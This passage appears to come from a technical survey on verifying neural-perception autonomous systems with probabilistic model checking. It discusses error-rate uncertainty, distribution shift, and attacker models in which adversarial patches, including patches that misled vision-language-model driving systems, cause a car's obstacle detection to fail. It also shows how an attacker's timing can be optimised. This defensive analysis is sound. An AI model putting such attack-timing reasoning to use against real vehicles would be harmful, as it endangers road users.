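A robot and two moving obstacles on a grid of 10 by 10 cells have 100³ = 1,000,000 possible arrangements. A third obstacle, or a variable for the robot's estimate of its own position, would raise the number to 100 million. This exponential growth is called state explosion.

Gross and colleagues measured how much a policy reduces the size of several models, including this grid:

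| Environment | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Transitions in the MDP | Transitions in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Grid, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |
| Grid, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 211,956,692 | 52,433,826 |
| Grid, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 |

The saving depends on how much of the model the policy visits. The taxi's policy reaches only 3% of the states. On the grid, the chain keeps more than 90% of the states but only a quarter of the transitions, because it contains one action per state.

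On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Storm ran out of memory on the full 10 × 10 model but could check the chain. COOL-MC also handled the 11 × 11 grid but failed on the 12 × 12 one. For the 10 × 10 grid, building the chain took 3,106 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds per state, and checking it took another 226 seconds.

### A robot reduced to five risk levels

A real robot's laser scanner produces too many different readings to list as states, so *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* approximates the induced chain from sampled runs. Dong, Zhao and Huang trained a policy to steer a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, past obstacles to a goal, and tested it in simulation and in a laboratory.

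At each moment of a run, they assigned the robot to one of five risk levels, mostly according to its distance from the nearest obstacle. The lowest level is more than 3 metres away, the next two are 2–3 metres and 1–2 metres, the fourth is closer still, and the fifth is a crash. If the robot went from level i to level j a total of n(i, j) times, the estimated transition probability is

p(i, j) = n(i, j) / Σ n(i, k), summed over all levels k

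A second chain records whether the mission is still under way and ends it at each step with probability 1/L, where L is the average mission length in the tests. The two chains move together on shared actions, and the checker computes the probability that the mission ends without a crash. As a measure of robustness, it also computes what share of the runs that reach the highest risk level short of a crash still finish safely.

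The results changed little after about 300 runs. Dong and colleagues also recalculated the properties during training and found that standard training did not improve them. They conclude that a developer who wants a dependable robot has to include dependability in the training objective.

With so few states, the chain is easy to check, but it leaves out the robot's speed and direction. A robot 1.5 metres from a wall is in the same state whether it is driving towards the wall or away from it. The model of mission length also distorts the result. Suppose the robot crashes with probability 0.01 per step and every mission lasts 100 steps. The true probability of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, but the model gives 0.50, because it ends many missions early and counts them as successes.

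### Missions made of scenarios

One way to model a longer mission is to make each step coarser. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that inspects a nuclear storage facility by visiting four waypoints. In the paper's chain, each move between waypoints uses battery charge, carries a fixed risk of entering a forbidden zone, and draws a random radiation level. A second module slows or stops the robot if the radiation is too high. There are at most 6,363 combinations of seven locations and outcomes, 101 battery levels, three radiation levels and three operating modes, not counting a few smaller variables. But because the risk of each move is a single fixed number, the model can't show how that risk depends on perception.

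*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* keeps that connection by building the mission from its separate chains for each environment condition. A scenario is one condition lasting a given number of steps. For TaxiNet, the conditions are bright and dark, with 20 steps each. The network classifies the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but 53.87% of dark ones.

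The checker summarises each scenario in a matrix A and a vector b. A(s, s′) is the probability that an aircraft starting in state s finishes the scenario in state s′ without an error, and b(s) is the probability that it makes an error on the way. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

The second term adds the probability of failing in the first scenario to the probability of surviving the first and failing in the second. An analyst can therefore model any mission by multiplying and adding matrices, without running the model checker again.

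The following results are for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9. Each is the worst case over all such starts:

| First scenario | Second scenario | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled images | Pooled images | 0.307 |

The pooled model uses one table for all the images, as the original TaxiNet study did. Its result is ten times too high for a mission in bright light and just over half what it should be for a mission in the dark.

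### Bounds for an unknown route

Often nobody knows in advance which conditions will occur, or in what order. The study's main rule covers this case. The analyst looks for a condition φ on the starting distribution and a number ε such that, for every scenario, a start that satisfies φ has two consequences. The probability of an error is at most ε, and the runs without an error finish in a distribution that satisfies φ again. The probability of an error in k scenarios, in any order, is then at most

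1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

One example in the study has a single scenario and two safe states. From state 1, the system moves to state 1 with probability 0.6, to state 2 with 0.2 and to an error with 0.2. From state 2, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The condition φ requires that neither state has a starting probability above 0.7. The worst starting distribution puts 0.7 on state 1 and 0.3 on state 2, which gives an error probability of 0.7 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.17. (The paper gives 0.15, which is too low for this start.) Among runs without an error, the distribution over the two states satisfies φ again, so the probability of an error within three repetitions is at most 1 − 0.83³ = 0.428. The exact probability from that start is 0.407.

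The bound is sometimes looser. In a second case study, a simulated race car uses laser readings to drive through left turns, right turns and straight segments. For tracks without left turns, the rule holds with ε = 0.13, which gives a bound of 0.427 for four segments, whereas the exact worst case for four right turns is 0.069 if the car starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9. For TaxiNet in any mixture of light and dark, ε is 0.306, and the bound after ten scenarios is 0.974, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. The rule works best where a scenario carries almost no risk. On straight segments, the race car has ε = 0 from a wide range of starts, so the bound stays at 0 for a straight track of any length.

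The summaries save time only when a mission is long or there are many different missions to analyze. Computing them for TaxiNet took 79.56 seconds. This is done only once, and combining them takes almost no time. Without them, PRISM took 481.692 seconds, about six times as long, to compute the error probabilities for 64 bright scenarios in a row, but only 7 seconds for two scenarios.

### Combining simulations instead of chains

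In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) combine scenarios without abstracting perception. They simulate a car with a neural controller separately on a straight road, at an intersection, on a roundabout and on a curve, then estimate what would happen on routes that join these pieces. A car leaving a straight road reaches the intersection at a different speed and angle from one that a simulator places there, so the method gives more weight to simulated runs whose starting states resemble those of cars leaving the previous piece.

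In 15 minutes, this method produced on average 14.6 times as many runs as simulating each complete route. Its estimates also deviated less from those of a larger set of runs, by 0.029 on average compared with 0.039. The advantage comes from reusing runs for many routes. When Pomalapally and colleagues divided the 15 minutes among the four pieces, the two methods were about equally accurate.

Most of the combined estimates were within 0.08 of those from complete routes. The largest difference was in the probability of a sustained sharp turn on a route with its last three pieces in random order. The combined estimate was 0.426 and the direct estimate was 0.310. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this to starting states in the separate simulations that didn't match the states in which cars arrived. Reweighting can't correct the estimate when cars arrive in a state that no simulation started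 from.

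## How far can error rates measured on test data be trusted?

The model has so far used 0.9 as the exact probability that the braking car's network detects the obstacle. In practice, this number is an estimate from test images, and it can mislead for four reasons. There may be too few images, the detection rate may vary within a single state of the model, errors may come in runs, and conditions on the road may differ from those in the images. Collecting more images of the same kind helps only with the first problem.

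### Too few images

Suppose the 0.9 comes from a test in which the network detected the obstacle in 180 of 200 images. A true rate of 0.87 or 0.93 could easily have produced the same count. A Clopper-Pearson interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. Its lower end is the rate at which 180 or more detections would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the rate at which 180 or fewer would. For this count, the interval is [0.85, 0.94]. Intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

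The car collides only after three missed detections in a row, so an uncertainty of nine percentage points in the detection rate can change the collision probability about 16-fold. With a detection rate of 0.94, the probability is 0.06³ ≈ 0.0002. With a rate of 0.85, it is 0.15³ ≈ 0.0034.

An interval MDP (IMDP) puts the uncertainty into the model. Each transition has an interval instead of a single probability, and the probabilities may take any values inside their intervals as long as those for one action add up to 1. To bound the risk of an unwanted event, the checker takes the worst case over the actions and over the probabilities:

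x(s) = max over actions a of max over allowed p of Σ p(s′) · x(s′)

To compute the inner maximum, the checker gives every next state its lower bound, then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and moving to the next most dangerous whenever a state reaches its upper bound. For example, three next states might lead to a collision with probability 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and have transition probabilities in the intervals [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.4, 0.6]. The lower bounds add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3. The most dangerous state gets 0.2 of this and the next one gets 0.1, so the maximum collision probability is 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.1 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.18. Starting with the safest state instead gives the minimum, 0.08.

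Value iteration repeats this calculation in every round, so it may use a different probability each time a run passes through the same state. A real network may instead have a single, unknown error rate. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, define both fixed-rate and varying-rate versions. They choose the varying one because they want a guarantee that holds for any admissible rate at each step, and because it needs less computation while the system runs.

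Assuming a fixed but unknown detection rate can give different results from letting the rate change between looks. Suppose the unwanted event is a detection followed by a miss, which makes the car brake and then release the brake. With one fixed rate p between 0.85 and 0.94, the event's probability p(1 − p) is at most 0.85 · 0.15 = 0.1275. If the rate may change between looks, the maximum is 0.94 · 0.15 = 0.141. The varying version includes every fixed rate, so its bounds are valid in both cases but sometimes wider than necessary. For three misses in a row, the maximum is 0.0034 in both versions, because the lowest detection rate is the worst case at every look.

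Intervals that start at zero cause a separate difficulty, because checkers must know which transitions are possible when they search the graph for states that cannot reach the target. TaxiNet, the network that guides aircraft along a taxiway, classified none of 2,101 images of left-heading aircraft as right-heading. The 95% interval for this error is [0, 0.0018], so the transition may or may not be possible. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes another source of such intervals. If the dynamics are known only roughly, a cautious estimate of where the system can go may include transitions that no sampled run took.

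### Confidence intervals for TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to calculate how the limited number of test images affects TaxiNet's results. FACT replaces each estimated probability with an unknown and derives an algebraic formula for the probability that the property holds. For the braking car with detection rate p, the formula would be (1 − p)³. FACT then uses the counts in the confusion matrix to bound all the unknowns at once, and searches within those bounds for the formula's smallest and largest values. Each unknown has the same value wherever it appears in the formula, so FACT treats the error rates as fixed.

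This approach was slow. For N = 4, which allows three moves, FACT produced intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. The point estimates were 0.009 for leaving the taxiway and 0.017 for turning too far, and the paper plots the intervals on scales that run to 0.04 and 0.06 respectively. For longer runs, FACT gave no result within two hours, although PRISM had analysed much longer ones almost instantly using point estimates.

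Even the results for N = 4 could be obtained only by leaving out transitions that never occurred in the data, although these should still have unknown probabilities. With these transitions included, FACT could analyse only the risk of turning too far, and only up to N = 3. That took 140.676 seconds, compared with 5.783 seconds without them. The two sets of intervals were very similar, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model without the unobserved transitions.

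Păsăreanu and colleagues argue that a short horizon is enough because the system steers the aircraft only from one waypoint to the next. But the risk of leaving the taxiway keeps growing after the third move, and FACT could not compute an interval for any longer run. They also describe the whole analysis as average-case, not worst-case.

### Different rates within one state

A single state in the model often covers a range of real situations. Suppose each of the braking car's three looks falls somewhere in a ten-metre stretch of road, and the network detects the obstacle with probability 0.95 at the near end of the stretch and 0.85 at the far end. Test images spread evenly over the stretch might give an average of 0.9. If the car's speed and the timing of its camera put every look at the far end, the collision probability is 0.15³ ≈ 0.0034 instead of 0.001. Testing on a million images with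 the same even spread would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.9, which would then exclude the true rate of 0.85 at the far end.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, deal with this problem and with small samples together. Their system is a car with a detector that reports either an obstacle or none. They want a conservative model, one whose computed safety probability is never higher than that of the real car. Standard methods can produce such a model of the controller and the car's movement, so their contribution is the perception abstraction. They build it in three steps:

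1. Divide the distances to the obstacle into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of images.
2. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin.
3. Widen each interval to allow for changes in the rate within the bin.

Step 2 requires all the intervals to be right at once. If each of 20 intervals had a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one of them would probably be wrong. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore use a union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. For an overall confidence of 1 − α with n bins, they give each interval a confidence level of 1 − α/n. With 20 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.0025. For a bin with 180 detections in 200 images, this widens the interval from [0.85, 0.94] to about [0.82, 0.95].

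Step 3 uses logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve LR(x) to all the data and so estimates the detection rate at every distance x. The amount of widening for bin s is the change in this curve across the bin:

δ(s) = max LR(x) − min LR(x), for x in s

Widening the interval [p₁, p₂] from step 2 gives [p₁ − δ(s), p₂ + δ(s)]. The average rate in a bin lies between the lowest and highest rates there, so no rate differs from the average by more than the highest rate minus the lowest. If δ(s) is at least that large and the original interval contains the average, the widened interval contains every rate in the bin.

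For their synthetic tests, Cleaveland and colleagues used a detector whose rate at x metres is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35)))

The rate falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres, so the interval for a bin covering those ten metres must be widened by 0.24 on each side. A bin from 34 to 36 metres needs only 0.05. But narrow bins make the model larger, and they contain fewer images, which makes the Clopper-Pearson intervals wider.

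The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of test data, the true safety probability lies between the minimum and maximum that the checker computes. The proof first assumes that every widened interval contains all the detection rates in its bin. The model then allows the true detection probability at each exact position of the car, and the conservative model of the car includes the car's next position. The real car's behaviour is therefore among the behaviours over which the checker takes its minimum and maximum. The union bound shows that the assumption about the intervals holds with probability at least 1 − α.

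The theorem assumes that δ(s) is large enough in every bin, and the 95% confidence does not account for the chance that this assumption is false. If the detection rate drops sharply at one distance, perhaps because of a reflection, a smooth curve fitted to all distances will not show the drop. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the assumption largely held in their case studies and leave a theoretical treatment to future work.

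### Testing the conservative model

Cleaveland and colleagues compared their method with three simpler ones. The first uses point estimates, as in the distance-based tables of Badithela and colleagues, the second uses the confidence intervals without widening them, and the third takes its intervals directly from the logistic regression. In both case studies, a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second from 50 metres away and must stay more than 5 metres from it. The car brakes lightly or fully depending on the distance and the time to collision, but does not brake when the detector misses the obstacle.

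The first study used the synthetic detector described above. The second used the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To build the models, Cleaveland and colleagues recorded 181,000 detector outputs in 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran 500 trials with the braking system in control, and the car crashed in 330 of them. The 95% interval is therefore [0.62, 0.70] for the probability of a collision, or [0.30, 0.38] for the probability of safety.

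The table shows for which bin widths each method's range contained the measured safety probability:

| Method | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimates | Small bins at most | None |
| Intervals without widening | Very small bins only | Small bins only |
| Intervals from the regression | Almost the same results as with the true rates | Not for small bins |
| Full method | All | All |

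The regression did well on the synthetic detector because the true rates followed exactly the type of curve it fits. YOLO11's rates did not follow that type of curve, and the regression's intervals account for uncertainty about the best curve but not for the gap between that curve and the true rates. The failure of the point estimates is more worrying because most of the models described so far use them.

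The full method's ranges contained the right answer at every bin width partly because they are wide. A range from 0 to 1 would always contain it. Cleaveland and colleagues call their ranges "quite conservative" for larger bins, and on the synthetic detector 70% of the widening was enough. One strength of the CARLA result is that the models were tested on runs with different speeds from those used to build them, but all the runs came from the same simulator with the same obstacle.

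### Errors that come in runs

If the car's three looks always fail together, as they did in low sun, the collision probability is 0.1 instead of 0.001. Most real cases lie somewhere between that and full independence. Suppose the network misses the obstacle in 10% of all images, and successive looks have correlation ρ. After one miss, the next look fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9ρ, so the car collides with probability

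0.1 · (0.1 + 0.9ρ)²

| Correlation ρ | Probability of a miss after a miss | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.0036 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The detection rate is 90% in every row. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would go unnoticed in a confusion matrix, raises the risk slightly more than the full uncertainty from a sample of 200 images.

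An interval model does not solve this problem, although it lets the detection rate vary from step to step. Its bounds hold only if the rate stays inside the interval given everything that has happened so far:

0.85 ≤ Pr[detection at this look | all earlier looks] ≤ 0.94

If the looks always fail together, the probability of a detection after a miss is 0, far below 0.85. The model's upper bound of 0.0034 is then about 30 times too low, even though the average detection rate of 0.9 is well inside the interval. The theorem of Cleaveland and colleagues depends on the same condition, because its proof uses a detection probability that depends only on the car's current position.

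Correlation can also make the confidence intervals too narrow, because the Clopper-Pearson formula assumes independent images. The 181,000 outputs from CARLA came from 500 runs that started about 210 metres from the obstacle. A five-metre bin therefore holds roughly 4,300 outputs, and each run contributes eight or nine of them within less than a second. If the outputs from one run always agreed within a bin, the bin would hold only as much information as 500 independent images, and the interval would need to be about three times as wide.

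A modeller can partly account for dependence between errors by testing the network on whole sequences of images and counting how often one miss follows another. The model's state then includes the previous result, and the table of error rates has a separate row for "missed last time". This captures dependence between neighbouring images, but not a cause that lasts through the whole approach, such as a dirty lens. Handling such causes requires a separate table for each condition, as in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. Either change divides the same test images among more rows, which widens the interval for each row.

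### Conditions that differ from the test data

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways in which what a system encounters can differ from its test data. In one, control-based shift, a different controller takes the system to different states. For example, a car that brakes later sees more obstacles at close range. The overall accuracy changes, but the probability of each output in a given state does not, so a table that lists these probabilities for each state remains correct. This holds only if each state is narrow enough, because a new controller can also change which part of a distance bin the car usually passes through.

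A deployment shift changes the probabilities in the rows. If fog lowers the braking car's detection rate from 0.9 to 0.6, the collision probability is 0.4³ = 0.064, nearly 20 times the upper bound from the interval model. Pooling more images from different conditions doesn't help. For TaxiNet, a large mixture of bright and dark images would give a narrow interval around an accuracy that holds in neither bright nor dark conditions. Scarbro and Mangal therefore make their safety guarantee conditional on the true rates lying within the intervals.

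Peper, Miao and colleagues propose a way to check this condition in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They build an interval MDP from data collected in one environment, verify it, and then compare its intervals with data from the environment where the system will operate. Three numbers describe the result:

- **α** is the probability that the intervals fail to contain the true rates in the original environment.
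- **β** is the highest probability of failure that the checker finds in the interval model.
- **γ** is the probability, given the new data, that the rates in the new environment lie outside the intervals.

The system is guaranteed to be safe with probability at least 1 − β. This guarantee holds with confidence 1 − α in the original environment and 1 − γ in the new one.

The Bayesian calculation of γ starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, then updates this distribution with the new data. Suppose the braking car's network detects the obstacle in 88 of 100 images from a new city. The updated probability that the true rate lies in [0.85, 0.94] is about 0.76, so the collision probability in that city is at most 0.0034 with confidence 0.76. If the network detected the obstacle in only 70 images, the confidence would be practically zero. For a network with more than two possible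 outputs, Peper and colleagues draw many sets of rates from the updated distribution and calculate the share in which every rate falls inside its interval.

A γ of 0.24 means that no bound applies if the rates lie outside the intervals, not that the car collides with probability 0.24. The car may even be safer when the rates lie outside them. A network that detected 99% of obstacles in the new city would also fail the check, because 0.99 is above 0.94.

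The method has to combine the confidence values of the individual states into one. The guarantee requires the rates in all states to lie inside their intervals at once. If the states' rates are independent, the probability of this is the product of the individual values, which shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. Two states with confidence 0.9 give 0.81, and a hundred give about 0.00003. Peper and colleagues mention the minimum as a conservative choice, although it is still higher than the product. In their experiments, they use the median, because states with little data make the minimum very low. The median is useful for detecting a changed environment, but it can't serve as 1 − γ in the guarantee, because half the states may have a lower value and a dangerous run may pass through those states.

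Their first experiment has a simulated agent that must reach a waypoint without hitting two barriers, using noisy estimates of where the waypoint is. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. From the starting corner, the agent succeeded with a verified probability of at least 0.69. They then added a constant error to the estimates to create new environments:

| Environment | Actual success rate | Median confidence |
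|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (4 data sets) | 1.000 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Shifted by 2.45 to 3.00 (10 data sets) | 0.505 to 0.025 | 0.0000 |

The check separated the two groups perfectly, but these were easy cases. Peper and colleagues excluded shifts between 0 and 2.45 because they couldn't be certain whether the model still covered those environments. An engineer would most need help with such moderate shifts, since a system that fails half the time is easy to recognise without a model.

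In the second experiment, a simulated car has to build up speed to climb a hill and estimates its position from noisy images. The verified probability of reaching the top was 0.9991 from two starting points, but in both the car started near the top at close to full speed. The method needs separate data for every tile (here 100 images for each of 1,008 tiles), and Peper and colleagues name scalability as its main limitation.

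Wider intervals are more likely to contain the error rates in a new environment, but they also let the checker choose worse probabilities, which lowers the level of safety it can verify. If an engineer makes the intervals wide enough to fit almost any environment, verification guarantees very little.

### Why an attacker breaks the assumption

All these methods treat the input images as draws from a distribution that test data can reveal. An attacker instead chooses inputs because they cause errors, and can also choose when to use them. If an attacker causes an error in one of the braking car's three looks, the collision probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1² = 0.01. Causing errors in two looks raises it to 0.1, and causing errors in all three makes a collision certain. The network's accuracy on the test set is still 90% in every case.

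New road data may not reveal the attack either. Suppose an attacker makes all three looks fail on one drive in a thousand. The average detection rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8991, which is well inside [0.85, 0.94], but the collision probability doubles to about 0.002. If the attacker waits until the engineers have finished collecting validation data, that data will contain no trace of the attack.

Intervals wide enough to cover every possible attack would include a detection rate of 0, and the modeller could then conclude only that a collision is possible. To get a more useful bound, the modeller has to state what the attacker can change, how often, and with what knowledge of the system, and include those abilities in the model as choices.

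## How is an attacker who alters the network's input modelled?

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues fooled traffic-sign recognition networks by putting stickers on the signs. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, list this among the attacks that work in the physical world, not just on image files.

A sticker changes what the camera sees, while an attacker inside the car's software can change the pixels afterwards. Either way, the true state stays the same and only the network's report changes, so the attack belongs in the perception step of the model. (An attacker who falsifies a position signal or stored data changes other variables.)

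### Attacks that succeed with a fixed probability

Suppose somebody puts up a roadside patch that hides the obstacle from the braking car's network with probability 0.2 at each look. When the patch fails, the network still misses the obstacle by itself with probability 0.1. The probability of a miss is then 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.28, and the car collides with probability 0.28³ ≈ 0.022, compared with 0.001 without the patch. The model is still a Markov chain, with different numbers:

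```
[] !stopped & missed<3 -> 0.72:(stopped'=true) + 0.28:(missed'=missed+1);
```

This encoding suits an attack that is already in place and can't react, so only the light, the angle and the distance determine whether it works. Somebody has to measure the 0.2, and the result holds only for that patch.

Using one fixed probability that the attack succeeds at each look can also mislead, because the success rate can depend on distance. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on three driving systems built on vision-language models, which take in images and produce text. The patches were placed in a simulator, on a bus shelter beside a crosswalk and on a highway billboard. The systems recommended the attacker's unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of images, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without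 a patch. One system recommended it in 71.8% of all crosswalk images, but in 82% to 91% of those taken 10 to 25 metres away, where the car has to commit to braking.

The attack's successes also came in runs. Each approach supplied 8 to 12 images, half a second apart, and the longest unbroken run of successes averaged 6.2 to 7.8 images. If successes were independent, with a 75% success rate over ten images, the average would be about 5. Runs of successes make a collision more likely, as do runs of the network's own errors. If the patch works at all three looks on one approach in five and at none on the others, its success rate per look is still 0.2, but the collision probability is 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.001 ≈ 0.201, nine times the figure for independent looks.

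An attack's success rate is different from the collision rate. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports a patch that succeeded 100% of the time against four driving planners on one recorded drive. For the two most affected planners, the collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. A patch with a random texture also had a 100% success rate against one of the planners, but it didn't change any collision rate.

### Attacks as open choices

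An attacker who watches the car approach and decides when to strike doesn't act with a fixed probability. The modeller can leave the decision open, which turns the chain into an MDP:

```
[] !stopped & missed<3 -> 0.9:(stopped'=true) + 0.1:(missed'=missed+1);
[] !stopped & missed<3 & budget>0 -> (missed'=missed+1) & (budget'=budget-1);
```

The top line models an ordinary look. The bottom line models a look in which the attacker hides the obstacle, which is possible only while the variable "budget" is above zero. The query Pmax=? [ F missed=3 ] gives the collision probability under the worst attack. Pmin=? gives 0.001, because the attacker may also do nothing.

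The budget has to be part of the state because the future depends on how many attacks remain. With m misses so far and b attacks left, the worst-case collision probability is

x(m, b) = max( 0.1 · x(m+1, b), x(m+1, b−1) )

where x(3, b) = 1, and the option on the right exists only if b is above zero. A budget of k multiplies the number of states by at most k + 1.

The collision probability also depends on what the attacker knows when deciding whether to attack. In the program above, the attacker decides before the network has processed the image. An attacker who can run a copy of the network first will attack only at a look where the network would have detected the obstacle. With a budget of one attack, the car then collides if the network would have detected the obstacle at no more than one of the three looks, which has probability 0.1³ + 3 · 0.9 · 0.1² = 0.028.

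| Looks the attacker can spoil | Attacker decides before the network's output | Attacker decides after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.271 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 1 |

The patch, which hides the obstacle with probability 0.2 at each look, did more damage (0.022) than one certain suppression decided in advance (0.01), because it sometimes hides the obstacle at two or three looks. An attacker with a budget of one can hide it only once. The maximum bounds the damage from any attacker who stays within the stated limits, including one who acts at random, but not from an attacker who exceeds them.

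If the attacker decides in advance which single look to suppress, the choice doesn't affect this car's collision probability, because every look has the same detection rate. It does affect how often the attacker has to act. An attacker who suppresses the first look acts on every approach, while one who waits for the third look needs to act on only 1% of approaches and is much harder to notice.

Timing matters more when detection improves as the car gets closer. With detection rates of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the car collides with probability 0.0005 without an attack. Forcing only the first detection to fail raises this to 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.001, and forcing only the last to fail raises it to 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05. The maximum collision probability is 0.05, and the scheduler that attains it specifies when to attack.

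The same method works for the TaxiNet model of Păsăreanu and colleagues. Suppose that an attacker can dictate both of the network's estimates in a limited number of cycles, while the measured error rates apply in the others. An aircraft that starts centred and straight then leaves the taxiway within three moves with these probabilities:

| Cycles the attacker controls | Probability of leaving the taxiway |
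|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.387 |
| 3 | 1 |

An attacker limited to one cycle does best to wait until the network's own errors have taken the aircraft to the far right or far left, then prevent the last correction. This succeeds with probability 0.266 · 0.199 + 0.121 · 0.028 = 0.056. Turning the aircraft to the right at once and relying on the network to make two errors of its own succeeds with probability 0.199 · 0.172 = 0.034.

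The attacker's budget should be justified by how the attack works. An attacker can place a sticker in one trip to the roadside, and it may then affect every input, so the budget should limit the number of stickers rather than the number of altered inputs. For malicious software in the car, there may be no reason to assume any limit.

### Which outputs can an attacker cause?

So far the attacker has simply been able to hide the obstacle or dictate an estimate. In a more careful model, the attacker can choose only from a set B(s) of inputs that are possible when the true state is s. For a fixed policy π, the worst-case probability satisfies

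x(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) of Σ δ(s, π(ŝ))(s′) · x(s′), summed over all s′

The policy acts on the false state ŝ, but the system transitions from the true state s. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proved the corresponding result for rewards, that repeated substitution, as in value iteration, converges to the policy's value under the strongest attack. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) builds an MDP of this kind for an attacker who wants to maximise a safety cost. Zhang and colleagues restrict B(s) because an attacker who can show the policy any state may make the problem trivial, as with the car that always crashes.

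Finding the best policy against such an attacker is harder than evaluating an existing policy. In a three-state example, Zhang and colleagues took a policy that is optimal without an attack and let the attacker swap the states the policy observes. The policy's reward fell to zero, while a policy that acted at random was unaffected. They also proved that sometimes no policy is best in every state under such an attack.

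For a camera, B(s) depends on which network outputs the attacker can cause by changing an image. Engineers can estimate these outputs by running known attacks and recording which ones succeed, but the resulting set may be too small because a better attack may exist. They can instead use a neural network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on the output for every allowed change to an image. Verifiers simplify the network's calculations, so their bounds may include outputs that no real change produces, which makes the set too large.

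Suppose the braking car's engineers test 1,000 images of the obstacle against ε-bounded attacks, which may change each pixel value by at most ε:

- The network misses the obstacle in 100 images without any attack.
- A known attack hides it in 50 more.
- For 800 images, the verifier proves that no allowed change can hide it.
- For the remaining 50, both the attack and the proof fail.

The miss rate under the strongest attack is therefore between 0.15 and 0.20. If the images are representative and the looks are independent, the collision probability is between 0.15³ ≈ 0.0034 and 0.20³ = 0.008. The verdict depends on the limit that the car has to meet:

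| Highest permitted collision probability | Model with the known attack | Model with the certified bounds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Meets it | Meets it | The car meets the limit |
| 0.005 | Meets it | Exceeds it | Undecided |
| 0.002 | Exceeds it | Exceeds it | The car exceeds the limit |

A model built from known attacks can show that a system is unsafe, and a model built from certified bounds can show that it is safe, but neither can do both. An engineer who relied only on the known attack would have approved the car at a limit of 0.005.

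*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) shows how the overestimate arises. Its model has no attacker, but the encoding is the same. Katz and colleagues divided the inputs of networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision into cells, and a verifier listed all the advice a network might give in each cell. The MDP allows any of this advice throughout the cell and uses the worst, even if the network gives the dangerous advice only in one corner. Smaller cells reduce this error but take longer to verify. Using small cells only where the advice changes took 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 seconds for small cells everywhere. These networks have only four inputs, and Katz and colleagues say that the method will not scale well to images.

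Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) point to the same effect in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, which uses a worst-case analysis without probabilities. The more the computed set of control outputs exceeds the real set, the more conservative the verification result.

A certificate also covers only the changes that its threat model allows. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a proof for small changes to every pixel doesn't apply to it. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) argue in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that limits on individual pixel changes fail to capture the structure of many real visual effects, and they model geometric changes to the image instead.

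### Model checking a trained policy under attack

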